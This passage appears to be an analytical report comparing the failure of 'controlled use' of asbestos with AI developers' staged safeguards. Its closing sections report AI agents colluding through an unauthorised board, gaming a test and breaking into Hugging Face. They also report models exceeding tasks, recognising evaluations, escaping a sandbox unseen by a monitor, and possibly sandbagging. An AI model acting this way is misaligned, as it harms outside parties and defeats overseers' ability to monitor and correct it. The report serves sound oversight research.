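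This comparison may understate the value of disclosure, because the companies' actions were partly responsible for the slow response to Doll. Readers of Braun and Truan had a reason to think miners were safe. The ACGIH's committee could keep its limit without explaining away tumours in mice exposed at that level. An experiment published in 1954, just before Doll's article, would have made it much harder to blame his eleven cancers on the dirtier factories of the past. It might have brought the stricter limits of the 1970s forward by several years, when consumption was close to its peak.

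The strongest argument that withholding findings had a large effect concerns mesothelioma. Britain made it a compensable disease in 1966, only six years after the South African report, so officials could act fairly quickly on a rare disease with one main cause. Publishing the two Quebec cases in 1949 would not have proved anything, but it might have led pathologists elsewhere to look for more, and doctors could have recognised the pattern in the early or middle 1950s.

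Workers had the most to gain from disclosure, and warning them required no new research. Castleman writes in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* that large companies employed doctors who knew the literature but usually had no authority to tell workers that a material could give them cancer. Unions and workers generally did not know of the danger. Schachtman Law disputes this for American insulators, saying they had known about asbestosis since 1930. But asbestosis is a scarring disease caused by heavy dust, and knowing about it would not have told them about cancer or the risk to their families.

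Kenneth Smith, who had proposed the Quebec study, testified in 1976 about why Johns-Manville had not put warnings on its products. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), he said the company had to weigh the need for a label against its consequences, and that there would be "serious financial implications" if a label cut off sales. By the late 1940s such a label could have cited an editorial in the country's main medical journal. Even while scientists still disagreed on some questions, an insulator who read the label could have asked for a respirator, changed his clothes before going home or looked for other work.

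## Whether controlled use worked in practice

Controlled use had some success inside asbestos factories, where severe asbestosis became less common after the 1930s. It did much less for people who handled asbestos in shipyards and on building sites, and British building workers became the largest group at high risk of mesothelioma.

### Enforcement of the British rules

The 1931 regulations required exhaust ventilation on the dustiest factory machines but gave inspectors no numerical standard for judging the air in a workroom. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1974), inspectors prosecuted two firms under the regulations between 1964 and 1970, on four charges, and the fines totalled £220. The government had no records of earlier cases.

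Some later accounts say that only two prosecutions were ever brought under the regulations. The minister's answer doesn't support that, because the missing records may have included others. Even so, the industry faced fewer than one charge a year in the 1960s, which is very few given how enormously it had grown since 1931.

The small number of prosecutions under the old rules could mean that most firms obeyed them, or that inspectors preferred persuasion to the courts. New regulations came into force in May 1970. Within about four years, inspectors had brought 76 charges against 33 firms, roughly thirty times the earlier yearly rate, and won a conviction on every charge. Factory conditions can't have worsened that much so quickly, so either inspectors had been tolerating breaches or the new rules covered bad conditions that the old ones had allowed.

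The fines stayed small. The 76 convictions brought £5,340 in fines, or about £70 each. According to Hansard (1976), there had been 120 successful prosecutions and £7,800 in fines by the end of 1975, an average of £65. Paying the fine would probably have cost a firm less than installing a new ventilation system it needed.

Inspectors had a stronger power in the prohibition notice, which orders an employer to stop dangerous work. Hansard records that they issued 71 of these for asbestos offences in 1975, 129 in 1976, 47 in 1977 and a provisional 34 in 1978. The totals depend partly on where inspectors chose to look, so the fall after 1976 could reflect cleaner workplaces or fewer visits. Even so, more than forty years after the first regulations, asbestos accounted for almost half of the prohibition notices issued for health offences from 1975 to 1978 (281 of 581).

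The 1931 regulations may also have covered more workplaces than people realised. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Scope of asbestos industry regulations* reports a much later Court of Appeal decision that the regulations applied to any factory or workshop where the process involved handling asbestos. One process at issue was making a sealant paste for dry-cleaning presses. The decision came too late to reduce the asbestos dust in such workplaces.

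### Dust levels and the limits

Air measurements would be better evidence of compliance than court records, but few good ones exist from before the mid-1960s, and most of those are counts of all dust, not just fibres. Later fibre counts depended heavily on the technician's training.

The available readings show two kinds of failure. German workers who sprayed asbestos insulation worked in air containing up to 400 f/ml, 200 times the limit of 2 f/ml that Britain adopted for chrysotile. Any serious enforcement of a limit would have stopped that. American insulation workers had an average exposure roughly equal to the American limit of the time, yet nearly half of them were dying of asbestosis or occupational cancer. Stricter enforcement would have done little for them because the limit itself was too high.

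### Fewer severe cases in the factories

The best argument that control worked comes from the history of asbestosis. Bartrip points out that the Factory Inspectorate recorded 18 deaths from the disease in 1957, twice as many as in 1931. Over the same period, Britain's net imports of raw asbestos rose more than sevenfold, so deaths per tonne fell by about 70%.

This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was. The people who died in 1957 had breathed in the dust in earlier decades, when the country used less asbestos, and much of the 1957 tonnage had not yet had time to make anyone ill. Doctors in 1957 were also better at recognising asbestosis and would have missed fewer deaths, which has the opposite effect on the comparison. Bartrip acknowledges that other pairs of years give different results, but he is confident that deaths fell relative to the size of the industry.

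In his 1955 study of the Rochdale factory, Richard Doll also concluded that asbestosis and the lung cancer associated with it had become less common as men spent fewer years in pre-1933 conditions. Better ventilation would produce this pattern, but so would the delay between exposure and disease. Men with few years in the old conditions had usually started later, so they had had less time to fall ill by the time of the study.

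The pathologist Georgiana Bonser and two colleagues wrote in the same year that the regulations had "enormously reduced" workers' exposure to dust. They expected the severe scarring of earlier years to disappear, and "possibly" the cancer as well. They were right to be less sure about the cancer, which can result from smaller doses and takes longer to appear.

There is less evidence that tighter controls reduced cancer. Mill workers hired at Asbest from 1975 onwards had too few lung cancer deaths to measure an improvement. British lung samples show that later generations inhaled less asbestos, but not how much of the drop was due to dust control and how much to the declining use of amphiboles.

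### Builders, sailors and families

Rake, Gilham and colleagues (2009), in *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in the British population*, interviewed 622 people with mesothelioma and 1,420 people without it. They asked by telephone about every job and every home each person had had. They then compared men who had spent more than ten years in various kinds of work before the age of 30 with men in low-risk jobs, and estimated the lifetime risk for people born in the 1940s:

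| Work before age 30 | Odds of mesothelioma, compared with low-risk jobs | Approximate lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 50 times | 1 in 17 |
| Plumbers, electricians and painters | 17 times | 1 in 50 |
| Other recognised high-risk jobs | 15 times | 1 in 55 |
| Other construction workers | 7 times | 1 in 120 |
| Other industries that may involve asbestos | 5 times | 1 in 160 |
| No apparent exposure | – | 1 in 1,000 |

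Rake and colleagues give the lifetime risks for carpenters and for people without apparent exposure. The other risks in the table are the carpenters' risk scaled by the odds. The carpenters' odds are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26 to 97, but even 26 times the odds would be a very large increase. Patients may also try harder than healthy people to remember asbestos exposure. This matters less here than in most interview studies, because a man is unlikely to forget that he worked as a carpenter in his twenties.

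Men born in the 1940s started work in the later 1950s and the 1960s, a generation after the first regulations. Those regulations applied to factories and workshops, so a carpenter sawing insulation board on a building site had no exhaust hood, and no inspector checked his work. A hood would also have been hard to provide, because he worked in a different room every week and often for a different employer.

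Defenders of chrysotile can fairly object that the carpenters' risk is a poor guide to the danger of sawing chrysotile cement, because much of this board contained amosite, which is far more likely than chrysotile to cause mesothelioma. But amosite was also under controlled use at the time, and ILO Convention 162 still allowed it in 1986. Controlled use failed for amosite on building sites, and those sites are no easier to inspect when the material is chrysotile cement.

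Relatives of exposed workers had about twice the risk, roughly 1 in 500. Rake and colleagues identified no other environmental hazard, which seems to conflict with the mesotheliomas that researchers had traced to living near factories in London. But a national sample of 622 patients would include few people who had lived beside an asbestos factory, so a serious local danger could easily have gone unnoticed.

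People without apparent exposure to asbestos had a lifetime mesothelioma risk of 1 in 1,000. That is more than ten times the background risk, which is about one case per million people a year, or 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. Most mesotheliomas in people who thought they had never been exposed were therefore probably due to asbestos too, from buildings, home repairs or jobs in which they did not know it was present.

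The 1931 regulations also left out work on board ships. *Asbestos-related cancer in naval personnel* examined sailors who had attended the British nuclear tests of 1952 to 1967 and found 2.6 times the expected number of mesotheliomas. The excess was almost the same in a comparison group that had not taken part in the tests, so radiation does not explain it.

The naval study also lists earlier British figures by trade. Mesothelioma was about five times as common a cause of death as expected among metal plate workers, and about four times among plumbers, gas fitters and carpenters. The carpenters' figure is much lower than the figure of 50 that Rake and colleagues found, largely because the earlier research counted anyone recorded as a carpenter and compared each trade with the whole population, which included many other exposed people. Rake and colleagues compared men who had been carpenters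 for over ten years when young with men in low-risk jobs.

### Canada's challenge to the French ban

France banned asbestos in 1997. Canada, then a major exporter of chrysotile, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and argued that controlled use was a reasonable alternative. According to a critical account published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, Canada claimed that regulation could make the remaining hazard "undetectable". That may have been true, but a risk too small for a study to detect can still cause deaths.

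WTO rules forbid a country from treating imported products less favourably than "like" products made at home. A country that breaks this rule can defend itself by showing that its measure is necessary to protect human life or health. A measure is not necessary if a less restrictive one is reasonably available and gives the level of protection the country has chosen.

A panel heard the case first. Its report, *European Communities* (2000), found that the ban broke the general rule because chrysotile and its substitutes were like products, but that the health exception justified it. Countries may choose their own level of protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease. The panel doubted that controlled use could do this, especially in the building industry and among people doing their own home repairs. It also accepted evidence that a significant risk could remain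 even where employers applied the controls.

Canada appealed and lost again. In *European Communities* (2001), the Appellate Body agreed that the ban protected health and that France had no reasonably available alternative. It also reversed the earlier finding that asbestos fibres and their substitutes were like products. It reasoned that a fibre's danger affects how it competes with its substitutes, and that Canada had not shown the products were alike once this was taken into account.

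IBAS overstated the ruling a little when it welcomed it as confirmation that chrysotile has no safe threshold and that controlled use is not an effective alternative to a ban. WTO appeals are limited to questions of law, so the judges did not reassess the science. Canada also faced a very hard legal test, because it had to show that controlled use would protect people as well as a ban, and no control can do that if any risk remains. The ruling therefore means that a government may refuse to accept the remaining risk, however small. The panel's doubts about builders and householders are more relevant to whether control works, and the British figures for carpenters later supported them.

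In *EC – Asbestos*, Horn and Weiler criticize the Appellate Body's reasoning, about which one of its three judges expressed "substantial doubt", but they consider the outcome uncontroversial.

### From control to prohibition

Sweden changed its policy earlier than France, partly because it had evidence of harm to building workers. It prohibited crocidolite in 1973. Two years later Anders Englund, medical adviser to the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, presented a study based on the national cancer register. Because the register covered every cancer in the country, it included cases that a survey of asbestos factories could not have found. The study showed a cluster of mesotheliomas among people who had worked in construction, and another among former employees of a locomotive factory that had used crocidolite as insulation. *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* describes how press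 coverage of the study increased the pressure on officials to review their rules. By 1986 the country had a near-total ban.

Japan relied on controls for decades before it banned asbestos. A 1960 law aimed to prevent asbestosis, and in 1975 the government tightened its rules to prevent cancer, prohibited spraying in principle and encouraged employers to use substitutes. *Experience of Japan in Achieving a Total Ban on Asbestos* reports that asbestos imports nevertheless rose again in the late 1980s. Official encouragement and voluntary efforts by industry did not end the use of asbestos.

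Prohibition also depends on enforcement, as Brazil shows. Its Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. In August 2024 the state of Goiás passed a law allowing mining to continue for another five years, counted from when the state and the country's one producer agree on a plan to close the mine. The US Geological Survey (2026) reports that they had not agreed by the end of September 2025, and estimates that Brazil produced 150,000 tonnes of asbestos that year.

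### The American rule of 2024

The EPA issued a new chrysotile rule in March 2024, 33 years after an appeals court threw out most of its first attempt at a ban. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists the products the rule covers: sheet and other gaskets, oilfield brake blocks, replacement vehicle brakes, and diaphragms for chlor-alkali plants. These plants make chlorine and caustic soda by passing electricity through salt water, and the diaphragm keeps the chlorine and caustic soda apart.

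The plants had been the only American users of raw asbestos since at least 2015. They used an estimated 50 tonnes in 2025, down from the 803,000 tonnes used nationally in 1973. The United States has imported no fibre since 2022, and a ban on imports took effect in May 2024. Most of the plants must switch to other materials by 2029, and the rest by 2036. The last permitted asbestos gaskets, used in disposing of nuclear materials, may remain in use until the end of 2037.

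Chlor-alkali plants are about as favourable a place for controlled use as one could find, because there are few of them, each has a single operator, and the asbestos is part of fixed equipment. The EPA still judged the risk unreasonable, but it gave some plants 12 years to stop using asbestos and is relying on employers to control the dust until then.

Chemical industry associations argued that the rule went too far. The United Steelworkers objected that it gave interim protection to workers in titanium dioxide plants but not to other chemical workers who handle asbestos gaskets. Public health groups and firefighters' unions wanted the EPA to ban other fibre types and uses as well. The EPA considered revising the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea in July.

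On 19 November 2026 the appeals court dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. Engelhardt (2026) held that none of the challengers had standing, because none had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The industry associations had not identified their members, and the union had not named any exposed worker. The rule remains in force, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had justified it. Engelhardt noted that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits, but declined to say what that might mean for future cases.

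One of the firefighters' unions had cited government data showing that firefighters have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma. According to Gelman, the court considered the union's claim of increased risk too speculative to count as an injury. That standard is hard to meet for a disease with a latency of around 40 years, and by the time the harm to a particular firefighter is certain, it is much too late for a rule to prevent it.

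### Present production and use

The apparent fall in world asbestos production below a million tonnes in 2024 was probably an error in the data. The US Geological Survey's February 2026 figures put output at 949,000 tonnes in 2024 and 960,000 in 2025, with only about 310,000 tonnes a year from Russia. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) quotes an informed, unnamed source who called the apparent collapse "a bit of a mirage" and said newer data showed Russia producing at its usual level.

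The Survey's previous edition estimated Russian output at 600,000 tonnes. Using that figure for 2025 instead of 310,000 raises the world total to about 1.25 million tonnes, roughly a quarter of the 1975 peak. China and Kazakhstan each produce about 250,000 tonnes. World consumption has fallen a good deal since 2000, when it was about 2 million tonnes, but it shows no sign of ending soon.

Most asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. Builders and householders will therefore handle it, and British controls protected these groups least. It should do less harm per tonne than the asbestos in insulation board did, but how much less will depend on how often people cut or break the sheets.

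### Twenty years of Rotterdam meetings

Governments have never voted on whether to add chrysotile to the Rotterdam Convention's list, because listing requires consensus. They agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, and a few countries have blocked it ever since:

| Meeting | Countries reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
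| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia; Zimbabwe asked for a delay |

The lists of objectors for 2011 and 2017 come from Insurance Journal (2011) and IndustriALL's *Rotterdam Convention discredited as chrysotile asbestos fails to be listed*, and may be incomplete. In 2023, four former objectors, Canada, Iran, Peru and Ukraine, spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. Belarus had only just joined the treaty when it objected in 2025.

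In 2023 a group of countries tried to avoid the need for consensus by proposing a second list. Countries that accepted this list could add substances to it by voting. Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled* records that 92 of the 132 countries voting supported the change, seven short of the three-quarters majority it needed.

The deadlock affects more than export paperwork. Allan and colleagues report that at the 2025 meeting, the Swiss charity Solidar Suisse and some unions complained that the industry avoids health labels by citing the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that people can use it safely. A roofer who buys a sheet without a label may not know that he needs to take precautions. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for the next meeting, expected in Panama City in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

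### Limits for the asbestos already in buildings

Countries that have prohibited asbestos still need exposure limits, because people repair and demolish old buildings every day. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* estimates the danger from the fibres in people's lungs. The researchers examined samples from 257 patients treated for a collapsed lung and 262 who had had surgery for lung cancer. From older generations, they estimated that each amphibole fibre per milligram of lung adds about 0.01% to the lifetime risk of mesothelioma. People born since 1965 who have not worked with asbestos have about one such fibre per milligram, so their risk is:

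1 × 0.01% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

The forecast risk of mesothelioma for people born after 1965 is about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk that Rake and colleagues found for apparently unexposed people born in the 1940s. It is roughly ten times higher, or 1 in 1,000, for some exposed workers and probably for people who occupy the most contaminated buildings. These are forecasts because most people born after 1965 have not reached the ages at which mesothelioma is common. They do not show whether the asbestos still in schools and other buildings is a lasting or a declining danger.

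The European Union had this kind of work in mind when it lowered its limit from 0.1 to 0.01 f/ml in Directive 2023/2668, which member states had until December 2025 to put into national law. A worker who spent 45 years at the new limit would accumulate 0.45 fibre-years per ml. On the EPA's 1986 models, that exposure would cause about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 76 at an earlier limit of 2 f/ml.

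A limit this low is hard to check with a light microscope, which cannot distinguish asbestos from other fibres of the same shape. Other fibres in ordinary building dust could push the count over 0.01 f/ml even with no asbestos in the air. The directive therefore requires electron microscopy, or a method at least as good, from December 2029. Each country must then either count the thinnest fibres and keep the limit of 0.01 f/ml, or leave them out and apply a limit of 0.002 f/ml.

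An exposure limit does little to protect an electrician who spends ten minutes drilling into a school ceiling, because nobody will measure the dust. He needs to know before he starts whether the ceiling contains asbestos. British law requires those responsible for non-domestic buildings to find this out. The British Safety Council's *The duty to manage asbestos* explains that the findings go into an asbestos register, the basis for a plan that should be reviewed at least once a year.

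Inspectors still bring few cases. The British Safety Council counted three prosecutions in the six months before a recent campaign about these duties. But the fines are now large enough to matter to a small firm. HSE (2026) reports that a court in Llandudno, Wales, fined one company £36,000 in July 2026, plus £8,867 in costs, and gave it 16 months to pay.

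## What the asbestos record suggests about containing dangerous AI capabilities

Some AI developers expect their models to gain dangerous abilities and plan to contain them in stages. They name levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. They claim that a company can safely build and sell a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, as long as the safeguards keep pace with the model's abilities.

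The closest equivalent to an AI capability threshold in the asbestos record is the British dust datum of 1931. The datum only identified the machines that needed hoods and fans, and factories went on using those machines. Similarly, a capability threshold determines which models need more protection but doesn't cap what they can do. A threshold limit value, by contrast, caps how much of a hazard may reach people.

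The claim also has the same three parts as "safe use". Adequate safeguards must exist for each level of ability, the developer must know when a model has reached that level, and the safeguards must be running wherever people use the model. The parallels with asbestos below are this report's inferences from the two histories, not conclusions of the evaluators and companies whose findings it uses.

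### Thresholds, risk reports and a proposed ban

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies the policy to the company's models. The policy has thresholds for automating AI research, which could make development much faster, and for creating new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had updated both thresholds since its previous report in February. Anthropic also assesses misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend.

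Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults it doesn't know about. If a model did have such a fault, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe. It also lists weaknesses in this argument: models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

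Anthropic has slightly raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company kept "very low" in February 2026 and changed it to "low" in August.

Controlled use of asbestos sometimes included a promise to stop, as in Canada's minerals policy. Anthropic's policy once included a similar commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defence is understandable because Anthropic's competitors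 might not stop, but the change makes the policy rely more heavily on the safeguards working.

Others want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

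This differs from an asbestos ban because the signatories want to stop something before anyone has built it. If they succeeded, there would be nothing like the millions of tonnes of asbestos in old roofs. But they would lift the ban based on expert consensus, and the asbestos record gives reasons to be careful about that condition. In 1986, governments, employers, unions and hygienists supported controlled use, although nobody had found a safe dose.

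### A limit made for one kind of harm

The American asbestos limit was based on a 1938 survey of lung scarring, and hygienists kept using it while evidence of cancer accumulated. An AI safety framework could fail in the same way if its thresholds cover only the dangers its writers had in mind.

There is some sign of this in AI. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the parts of Anthropic's policy then in effect mainly addressed people misusing models. Its commitments on harm that begins with a model's own behaviour were for future models. Less than a year later, several of the most serious incidents began with a model's own behaviour.

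The largest took place in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, and OpenAI was testing these ones on cybersecurity problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two other outside investigators found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main motive seems to have been learning how OpenAI scored the test.

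A developer who measures what one model can do alone could miss what hundreds of agents do together. Similarly, asbestos exposure limits based on lung scarring did not account for cancer. However, the hygienists had decades of published warnings about lung cancer, and developers did not have such a record for this danger.

Anthropic has also been much quicker than the hygienists to widen its list of harms. Within ten months of the pilot report, misalignment was the first danger covered in its main risk report, whereas the ACGIH kept a limit based on scarring for 24 years. The comparison is therefore a fair warning about harms nobody has listed yet, but it describes less well how developers react once they know of a harm.

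Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold is also difficult. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that such surveys are hard to calibrate and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the rating only because of other evidence.

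By August, direct tests were no longer much help either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to show how much further their abilities went. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

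Asbestos hygienists had crude instruments, but they could compare a measurement with the limit. A threshold for automated research depends on judging how much a company's models speed up its work overall, and careful people can easily disagree about that.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

AI developers, like the sponsors of the Saranac asbestos experiments, can largely decide which findings about their products to publish. They hold most of the evidence, including records of what agents did, internal test results and details of the safeguards.

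In October 2026, three METR researchers used the company's internal version of Anthropic's August risk report to assess it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

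The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to discover why.

The public and internal versions of the August report also differed on research speed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Internally, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was literally consistent with that figure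 but gave readers little idea of how close it was to two.

METR later had much better access for its own study of the same question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than a fear of lawsuits, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger. But the effect on outside readers is similar, because they have to take the evaluators' conclusion on trust.

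An important difference between the two cases is whether readers could tell that evidence had been left out. METR published its conclusions, stated that Anthropic had made redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. In the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but redacted nothing. When the Saranac Laboratory published its asbestos experiments in 1951, it left out the mouse tumours, and readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

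### Where the safeguards did not apply

British asbestos rules covered factories but not building sites. AI safeguards could have a similar gap if they run only where a developer expects trouble, rather than everywhere that people and agents use a model.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover chats with contractors, an average of about 12 million a month, between May 2025 and April 2026. The total does not show how many of these chats, if any, concerned weapons, but the gap shows that a safeguard can work in the main product while missing a large group of users for eleven months.

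Testing was another weak point. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, so they depend heavily on the test environment being isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

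The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a related problem, but it had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate is high, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour because the model's cyber safeguards were off.

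The AI and asbestos cases are similar in who was responsible. A testing partner, a contractor and a government institute each handled the model outside the developer's usual controls, much as shipyards and builders handled asbestos outside the factory rules. Harm caused by a safety test has no close asbestos equivalent, because the air pump used to measure dust does not release it.

The gap is wider when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't monitor how people then use the model, and users can remove its safeguards. This situation most resembles that of the carpenter sawing asbestos board, because the person at risk may never deal with the company that promised to control the risk.

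### No sign of harm

A study of the Wittenoom crocidolite mine that ended in 1968 would have found one case of mesothelioma, but more than 300 eventually appeared. A lack of observed harm is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed the harm.

Some reasoning about AI risk relies on such an absence. METR accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating in May 2026 partly because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Anthropic argues in its August report that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models. Both are reasonable evidence. Someone would probably have noticed if a model could do all the work of a research field, but a fault that rarely appears is much easier to miss.

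Anthropic first examined about 141,000 test records and found three incidents of unauthorised access. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though the evidence was in the company's own files.

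A more basic problem arises if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good results harder to interpret, although it does not mean that the model changed its behaviour.

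Suppose a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and misbehaved half the time when it did not. If it suspected 96% of tests, its failure rate would be:

0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%

An evaluator who ran 100 tests would expect two failures, and would see none about 13% of the time. Yet if the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave in half of the cases where it had an incentive to. This example shows how a model could fail rarely in tests but often outside them. The numbers are invented, apart from the 96%, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

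The same uncertainty affects an apparent improvement in newer Claude models, which misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed its July incident but more often remarked that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this. Asbestos factories in the 1950s presented a similar problem, since fewer cases could mean cleaner air or too little time for disease to appear. Waiting eventually settled the question for asbestos, but settling it for AI will also require tests that the models do not recognise.

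Developers often monitor an AI agent by having a second AI system check its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six.

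AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, without setting off a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected version of the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was tested without its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions.

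Asbestos measurement improved over the century. AISI's results suggest that AI is becoming harder to monitor, because the models are improving faster than some monitoring methods.

### Problems with the analogy

Asbestos is a single case, and people remember it because control failed. Anyone who picks a disaster and looks for similarities with a new technology will find some. A fairer test would be to list hazards that experts once judged controllable and count how often they were wrong. The list would include vinyl chloride, which industry still uses under a far stricter limit. The asbestos record can therefore show how a belief in safe control may survive contrary evidence, but it is not a basis for estimating how likely that is with AI.

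The selection problem also affects the AI evidence. Anthropic appears often above partly because it published long risk reports, searched its own records and let outsiders criticise the results. A company that disclosed less would have fewer known faults. Litigation distorted the asbestos record in a related way.

Timing is probably the largest difference. Because mesothelioma takes so long to appear, defenders of controlled use could wait a whole working life for evidence against them. Failures of AI systems have usually come out much sooner:

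| Failure | When it occurred | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Mainly 7–13 July 2026 | 27 August 2026 |
| Mythos 5's actions during the AISI test | July 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Claude's access to an outside system in a fourth misconfigured test | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Missing weapons filters on contractor chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

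Even the slowest of these took about 15 months from beginning to disclosure, whereas the Quebec file on cancers in asbestos workers stayed unpublished for decades. Early disclosure lets engineers correct problems, and in AISI's case they did so quickly. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. Britain, by contrast, took nearly four decades to replace its 1931 asbestos regulations.

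But the table can include only failures that someone discovered. Anthropic's report considers a slower danger, diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, for example in safety research. No single result would look wrong. If this happened, people might notice only after relying on the work for a long time, and the comparison with the latency of asbestos disease would be much closer.

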